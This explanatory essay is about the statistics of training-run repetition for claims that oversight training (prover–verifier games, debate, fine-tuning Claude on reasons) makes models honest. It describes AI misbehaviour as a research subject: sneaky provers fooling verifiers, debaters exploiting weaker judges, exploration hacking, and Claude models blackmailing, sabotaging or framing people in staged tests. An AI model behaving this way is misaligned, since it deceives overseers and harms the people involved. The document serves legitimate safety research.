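In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, where earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They found that a median score needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. For studies with few runs, they recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

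This is a sensible way to compare typical performance, but it doesn't suit a claim about failures. If a recipe fails in one run in five, every failure may be in the discarded bottom quarter. When failures are more common, the interquartile mean can be a score that no run came close to. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten runs of a model trained to operate websites, of which about 40% scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. Their interquartile mean was 0.56. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which is more useful here because readers can find the share that passed any honesty cut-off.

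*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends tolerance intervals when the behavior of individual agents matters more than the average. A tolerance interval gives the range in which most new runs will score. The simplest version needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. After 59 runs, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of new runs will score no lower than the worst of the 59. In the BERT runs by Choi and colleagues, all of which passed, the worst score was 79.8%, a figure a developer could report without choosing a cut-off.

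### Mistakes in counting runs

Some apparent repetitions are not new runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) likewise counts training that resumes after an interruption as part of the original run, even if the computer logs it separately.

Runs that share a seed may also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an AI agent's own memory, 15 runs used only three seeds and were worth about four independent observations. Those runs split 8 to 7 between two outcomes, but 220 runs with 44 new seeds split 39 to 173, with eight in between. If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 18% with 15 independent runs and 53% with four.

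Adding seeds until the result looks clean is a more serious error. Suppose a recipe fails 30% of the time. Three runs will all pass 34% of the time, so a developer who discards every batch with a failure has an 88% chance of getting a clean batch within five attempts. The published bound of 63% would be meaningless because this procedure would usually produce it.

A developer who keeps every run can still raise the error rate by adding runs after a failure. Suppose the true failure probability is 5%, and the developer wants to show that it is lower. The chance of 59 clean runs is 4.8%. If the developer extends the experiment after a failure to 93 runs with one failure allowed, and then if needed to 124 with two, the total chance of passing at some point is 9.3%. Each bound would be correct if the developer had planned only that number of runs, but the three attempts together have nearly twice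 the stated error rate.

*Below the Noise Floor* shows how easily the number of runs can depend on the results. The team reported every seed, but they ran seeds as computing time became available and ran fewer for comparisons that already seemed settled. That is reasonable for exploration, but it makes an exact failure bound hard to justify.

A developer who wants the option of adding runs can divide the permitted error among the planned checks, as Choi and colleagues suggest. With 2.5% for each of two checks, a 5% bound requires either 72 runs with no failures at the first check or at most one failure in 110 runs at the second. The total chance of wrongly approving the recipe then stays below 5%. For comparisons between algorithms, *AdaStop* (Mathieu, 2023) provides a test that checks the results in stages and stops once it has enough evidence, while controlling the overall error rate.

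Stopping early is always safe once the claim can no longer pass. If the plan requires 59 clean runs, testing can stop at the first failure. A recipe that fails 30% of the time would first fail after 3.3 runs on average, so testing a bad recipe takes far fewer runs than testing a good one.

Crashed runs belong in the total too. Suppose two of 12 runs collapse and the developer drops them, leaving ten runs with no failures and an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If collapsed runs count as failures, the correct bound is 44%. If a power cut stops a run, the developer can resume it or repeat it with the same seed, because the recipe didn't cause the interruption.

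Reporting only the best seed removes most of the information about how often a recipe fails. A recipe that fails half the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good model in five attempts. If readers know only that the best of five runs passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 99%, compared with 95% for a single unselected run that passed. In a survey of the documentation for 300 fine-tuned models, Choi and colleagues found two that described the released model as the best of three seeds and none that stated how often training failed.

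Researchers can search for a good seed without meaning to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and found a difference of nearly two percentage points between the best and worst. The paper warns that many teams working on similar methods may collectively search for lucky seeds without knowing it, and recommends publishing the minimum and maximum scores. Developers run the same risk when they adjust settings based on results from particular seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends choosing settings on one set of seeds and testing them on another. A failure bound should count only the runs from the second set.

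### From a claim to a number of runs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that oversight training keeps a particular pretrained model honest. To make this testable, the developer counts a run as failed if its final model has an honesty rate below 90% on a fixed set of questions, and tries to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail. Each run starts from the same pretrained model and uses new seeds for everything that comes later.

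Earlier trials suggest that the honesty test catches at least 80% of failed runs. If a recipe fails 5% of the time, the test would therefore catch at least 4% of all its runs, so the developer has to show that the true rate of caught runs is below 4%. The table lists three plans that can show this, and the chance that each would approve a recipe whose true failure probability is below 5%. These figures apply only if the test raises no false alarms.

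| Caught failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if 1% of runs fail | Chance of passing if 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 117 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 156 | 87% | 54% |

The developer expects a failure probability of about 1% and wants at least an 80% chance of success, so plans 156 runs with at most two caught failures. The developer records the recipe, the questions, the cut-off and how to treat crashes before the first run. The runs stop if a third failure is caught, which will take 12 or 13 runs on average if the recipe actually fails 30% of the time.

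Whether 156 runs are practical depends on the price and length of each run. At $32 a run, the price of one of the early GPT-4o experiments with insecure code, they would cost about $5,000. If each run took five days, like the original reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3, running them one after another would take more than two years. A developer with a smaller budget could settle for showing that the failure rate is below 10%, which takes 36 clean runs with the same test. Ten clean runs would show only that the recipe fails less than 32% of the time.

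## Judging a claim that rests on only a few runs

Few developers will train 156 models to support one claim, and published work on oversight training usually rests on far fewer runs. Judging such a result takes more than counting the runs. One run that nobody selected for its score can be better evidence than the best of several, and tests on slightly different training recipes can partly make up for having few seeds.

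### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of training a prover and a verifier against each other. A small verifier network answers a yes-or-no question, and a stronger prover network gets a higher reward the more likely the verifier is to answer yes, whether or not that answer is correct. In one task, each picture was a 10-by-10 grid containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could see only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to direct it to a location. A good verifier checks that location and answers yes only if it finds a plus of the right colour.

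To test a finished verifier, the researchers froze it and either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would make the verifier accept. On their measure of resistance to false claims, the verifier scored 1.00 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second, while a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0.

The high scores come from the best of four seeds, and the researchers do not report the other three. They also chose the best checkpoint, because the verifier's performance fluctuated during training. Their result shows that the recipe can produce a robust verifier, but not how often it does.

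For a simpler task, the paper doesn't report the number of seeds, and the researchers kept training until the verifier's score was perfect. Every run that finishes therefore has a perfect final score, so readers can't tell from the score how often or how quickly training succeeds.

Kirchner and colleagues extended the prover-verifier game to language models solving school mathematics problems. They do not say how many times they repeated a run with a new seed, and their main training curves come from a single pair of prover and verifier. The several rounds of training were not independent repeats, because each new verifier learned from the solutions of earlier provers. To find out whether people could check the solutions, the team collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors. With that many judgements, they could measure this precisely, but only for one series of models.

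The team did vary the verifier's computing power relative to the prover's. Training went much the same way at ratios between 0.1% and 1.6%. At 0.01%, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the two models were equally large, the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause of these failures. If they trained each size only once, an unlucky seed could also be the cause.

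They had also tuned one important setting, the share of older solutions in the verifier's training data, by checking whether the verifier became more robust over the rounds. The same improvement in the main run is therefore partly a product of the tuning. They tuned the setting at one verifier size and reused it at the others, so the improvement at those sizes is better evidence for the recipe.

### Debate

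In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defended different answers, and a judge saw only their arguments and quotations from the story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier debates (p < 10⁻⁶).

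The paper does not report the number of seeds. The researchers tested final-round checkpoints on 433 questions, so the tiny p-value does not account for variation between training runs. The more the gain varies between runs, the weaker it is as evidence that the recipe works. Suppose the recipe has no effect on average and its gains follow a bell curve. A single run will then show a gain of 4 points or more about one time in 44 if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about one time in six if the standard deviation is 4 points.

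Two details make luck a less likely explanation. The researchers chose the reward and learning rate by how often the debaters won, not by how accurate the judge was, so their choices did not directly favour the main result. They also trained a separate model for debates with one speech per side instead of two, and the judge was just as accurate. This second model was trained slightly differently, but it would probably have done worse if the first result had been luck.

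The comparison with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, is less well supported. The judge's accuracy did not improve as the two-speech consultants became more persuasive. It tended to improve with a separately trained one-speech consultant, but not significantly (p > 0.15). A claim that debate training helps judges but consultancy training does not would need several runs of each.

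Even with more runs, the experiment would support a claim about judges, not about whether models are honest. Each question had one debater defending the right answer and another defending a wrong one, so training rewarded the model for arguing well on either side.

The newest experiments use reinforcement learning and have mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by having it debate before a weaker judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper describes another 2026 result, from Kenton and colleagues, as the first evidence that debate training reduces such exploitation compared with training against a judge alone. Their judge-only runs peaked and then declined, while the debate runs held steady.

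Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak accuracy. That figure supports a claim about the training recipe only if they calculated it from runs with different seeds.

To keep debate training stable, the team used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the model to write better solutions. Slower training could by itself delay the point at which a model starts to exploit its judge. Separating that effect from the critic's requires a judge-only run at the lower learning rate, because more seeds of the original two recipes would still differ in training speed.

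A repeat by another team is useful because it changes much more than the seed, though the two teams may share code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, uses an extended version of a debate program by Arnesen, so an error in the original program could affect both projects.

### Training Claude on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in staged situations where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They used ordinary fine-tuning, with no judge rewarding answers during training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning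 about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The team reports one rate for each dataset in this comparison but doesn't say how many seeds it used. A reader can still estimate how much variation between seeds would explain the gap between 15% and 3%. If each rate comes from one run, the difference between two rates has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. The 12-point gap would then be within two standard deviations of zero only if runs on the same data had a standard deviation of at least 4.2 points, which is possible but fairly large for rates this low.

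Several related results support the same explanation. The rate fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data, and the team got similar results when it repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 examples. Training on a different dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement with far less text. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%. These results come from different training recipes, so they can't provide a failure probability. But chance would have to produce results that fit the same explanation several times, so the general finding is more secure than any single percentage.

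### A safety case that depends on how training ends

Some safety arguments need more than a good average. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent learns through debate, and they count it as honest if its answers are correct.

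The argument has four steps. Training must bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could get noticeably more reward by switching to any other policy. At such an equilibrium, the agent must rarely give wrong answers. Continued training must keep errors rare while the agent is in use. The company must be able to tolerate the errors that remain.

Even if theory shows that honest debaters do best at equilibrium, the company also has to show that its own training run reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. These checks can show at most that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. The debaters could still have settled into a dishonest strategy, even though a very different one would earn more reward.

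Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this possibility, and they list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as an open question. They think exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would then reinforce, is a more likely obstacle, but they call that judgement "mostly a hunch".

A steady reward is weak evidence that debate training has reached equilibrium. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the win rate between two copies of a model can stay the same while both copies keep changing their strategies. Repeated runs allow a stronger check, because debaters from different runs can play each other. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, and both debaters play each side equally often, a debater that consistently loses to one from another run has not reached equilibrium.

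A draw is weaker evidence, since every run may have missed the same strategy. Buhl and colleagues also propose freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. This test needs no second full run and examines the model the company intends to use.

### Smaller runs and shared checkpoints

Using a smaller model is the way to get many complete runs with the least compute. For a fixed amount of text, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so fifty-nine runs of a model one-hundredth the size would take about 60% as much compute as a single full run. These runs can show whether scores form clusters, and they give a bound on how often the small recipe fails.

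That bound does not carry over to the large model, because the chance of success can rise or fall with size. In oversight training, the outcome also depends on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier that checks it. Suppose a developer plans to use a verifier one-thousandth the size of the prover, but saves money by shrinking only the prover a thousandfold. The two models are then the same size, and Kirchner and colleagues saw no improvement in the verifier in that setting. Shrinking both models equally preserves the ratio, but the verifier may become too weak to check anything.

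Small runs are more useful when they cover several model sizes instead of one. If the failure rate stays low as the model and its checker grow, a clean result from one large run becomes more believable. If the rate rises between some sizes and falls between others, the small runs can't support a prediction about the large one.

Branching from a shared checkpoint keeps the model at full size. The developer trains once to a certain point, copies the model, and finishes training each copy with a different seed. If the copies separate 80% of the way through, ten branches take as much training in total as 2.8 complete runs.

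The drawback is that all branches share whatever happened before the branching point. Suppose 30% of runs go wrong before that point and none go wrong afterwards. There is then a 70% chance that all ten branches from one checkpoint pass. A developer who treated them as ten independent runs would report an upper bound of 26%, although the true failure probability is 30%. The developer can correctly claim only that at most 26% of completions from this checkpoint fail.

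Branching a run at several checkpoints can show when chance affects the outcome. If branches from an early checkpoint disagree and branches from a late one do not, the outcome became fixed between those two checkpoints. The developer can then use the remaining budget for new runs that cover that stage.

### Predicting the outcome

A mathematical analysis of training could in principle cover every seed. Anil and colleagues proved such a result for a game with one bit of information. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and is trained to get the verifier to guess 1. It can reveal the bit or send an uninformative message, but it can't misreport the bit. If both players learn together, the prover learns to reveal every 1, and the verifier learns to guess 1 only when the prover has revealed it. The result holds for any starting point where the prover has some chance of sending each permitted message, provided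 the learning rates are suitable and the verifier's training includes a term that discourages complete certainty.

The order in which the players adapt can reverse the outcome. If the prover has to choose its strategy first, knowing that the verifier will adapt to it, the prover ends up sending only uninformative messages, again from any such starting point. Training in that order with more seeds would only confirm the failure that the theorem predicts.

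The proof does not extend to the picture task or to language models. In the general version of the game, a verifier that ignores the prover can also be at equilibrium, so the researchers took extra steps, such as training the prover beforehand, to make this less likely. Kirchner and colleagues also proved that a suitable equilibrium gives a verifier that accepts correct solutions and can't be fooled, but they had no guarantee that training neural networks would find such an equilibrium.

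Where no proof exists, a simulation can help if it has correctly predicted the results of new runs, as Bottman and Oblomkov's did in a small test. A developer could use such a simulation to decide which rewards to try. To replace full runs, it would need a record of correct predictions on similar recipes, including some whose results were hard to guess.

An easier approach is to keep the reward far from the tipping point that Bottman and Oblomkov found, but a developer who uses a language model as the judge may not know where that point is.

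A reward that meets the theory's conditions may also train a model badly. In the theory behind the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a prover should always get a higher reward for writing the kind of solution it was assigned, correct or incorrect, than for writing the other kind. One reward that met this condition worked less well than one that violated it by giving the same penalty to every solution the verifier scored as less convincing than average.

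The researchers suspect that style was the reason. With the reward that met the condition, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier could do well by recognizing the sneaky prover's style, without learning to check the mathematics. Comparing only the rewards would not have revealed this problem.

### Testing one model closely

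If full repeats are impossible, the developer can put the effort into testing the model that people will use. Ordinary test questions are not enough, because a verifier may do well on them by spotting its usual opponent's habits. Attacks that keep learning during the test are harder to resist. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each finished verifier, using three different rewards. A verifier with 1% of the prover's computing power resisted all three after the first round, for the full 8,000 steps of the attacks. At 0.1%, two of the attacks kept finding ways to fool the verifier until a late round.

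A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the seed, but an unsuccessful one shows only that this search found none within its budget. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

Scoring the same models with a second judge is another test, and it requires no extra training runs. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge models that had learned to persuade their own judge. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned tricks specific to one judge. Two judges built from similar models may still share a weakness.

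The choice of situations matters at least as much as the number of attacks. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than some later Claude models in situations far from its training. A developer should therefore keep some kinds of situation out of training and use them only in the final test.

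This testing, however thorough, covers one set of weights, so another laboratory following the same recipe would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

### When a company deploys only one model

Seeds matter even to a company that will deploy only one model, because tests cannot show for certain whether that model is honest. If they could show that it was, it would make no difference to users that another seed would have produced a dishonest model, since they interact only with the deployed weights.

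Real tests miss some failures, so the company has to consider how likely a dishonest model was in the first place. Let p be the recipe's failure probability and s the share of failed runs that the test catches. If the test never fails an honest model, the chance that a model is dishonest even though it passed is

p(1 − s)/[p(1 − s) + 1 − p].

| Failure probability of the recipe | Chance that a passing model is dishonest, if the test catches 80% of failed runs | The same chance, if the test catches 99% |
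|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 64% | 8% |

Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same test, yet have good reason to trust their models to different degrees. Three clean runs of a recipe are compatible with a failure probability as high as 63%. At that rate, if the test catches 80% of failed runs, a new model that passes would still have about a 25% chance of being dishonest.

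The objection gets stronger as tests improve. If a test catches 99% of failures, the recipe matters much less, and a company might reasonably spend its money on better tests instead of more runs. But the company has to know how good its test is, and a test that does very well on known kinds of dishonesty may miss an unfamiliar kind.

Deployed weights may also change. Buhl and colleagues rely on continuing to train the agent while it is in use, so that it adapts to new situations. Each update introduces more randomness, and tests of the original weights do not cover the later versions. They also do not cover a model that a company trains next year with this year's recipe. Before that training begins, the main evidence about what the recipe will produce is the results of its earlier runs.

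### Choosing the best seed

A developer who has trained several models can also deploy the best one. Le and Cao discuss this strategy for image classifiers in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). They measured each model's certified robustness, which is the share of pictures for which a program can prove that no small change to the picture will alter the model's answer. Because each proof concerns one particular model, it remains valid however the developer chose that model, so the case for picking the best seed is unusually strong here.

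The researchers trained ten models on the MNIST handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They tried to verify each model on 100 pictures. For one size of permitted change to the pictures, the models averaged 54.3% certified robustness with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, while their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Anyone choosing among these models by accuracy would have learned almost nothing about their robustness.

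To test whether seeds that scored well on some pictures would also score well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. On MNIST, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the size of the permitted change. They repeated the experiment with ten models trained to recognize frost in photographs of Mars, and the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83.

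A developer gains more by choosing the best seed when the correlation between scores on the two halves is higher. If scores are equally spread out on both halves, a model that scores 10 points above average on the first half should score nearly 10 points above average on the second when the correlation is 0.97, but only about 3 points above average when it is 0.31.

The good seeds may have been more than lucky, despite the weak result for Mars. With ten models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79, and a test of 50 pictures is short. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how a longer test would behave, gives a correlation of 0.9 between two tests of about 1,000 similar pictures each. Using more pictures could make it much clearer which seeds are better, though it would not make the seeds more alike.

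Le and Cao give two reasons against picking the most robust seed. The first is that doing so tunes the seed on the test data, which inflates the winner's score. Retesting the winner on questions that played no part in the choice solves this problem. The second is that if changing the seed can improve robustness so much, there is little reason to think the model has learned the real structure of the task. This concern is harder to resolve, because a second test of the same kind may share the first test's gaps.

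As the table above shows, a developer who keeps training new seeds until one passes an honesty test will eventually succeed, even with a recipe that fails 90% of the time. If the test catches 80% of failed runs, the developer needs fewer than four attempts on average, and the chosen model has a 64% chance of being dishonest. The developer should therefore publish the number of attempts and every score, even if they will use only one model.

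The rejected models can also be used to check the final test. They come from the same recipe as the chosen model, so their failures are probably closer to any undetected failures in the chosen model than those of a model made dishonest on purpose would be. If the final test can't tell the rejected models from the chosen one, passing it is little reason to trust the chosen model. If it can, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the first test had already found these failures and the chosen model may have one that both tests miss.
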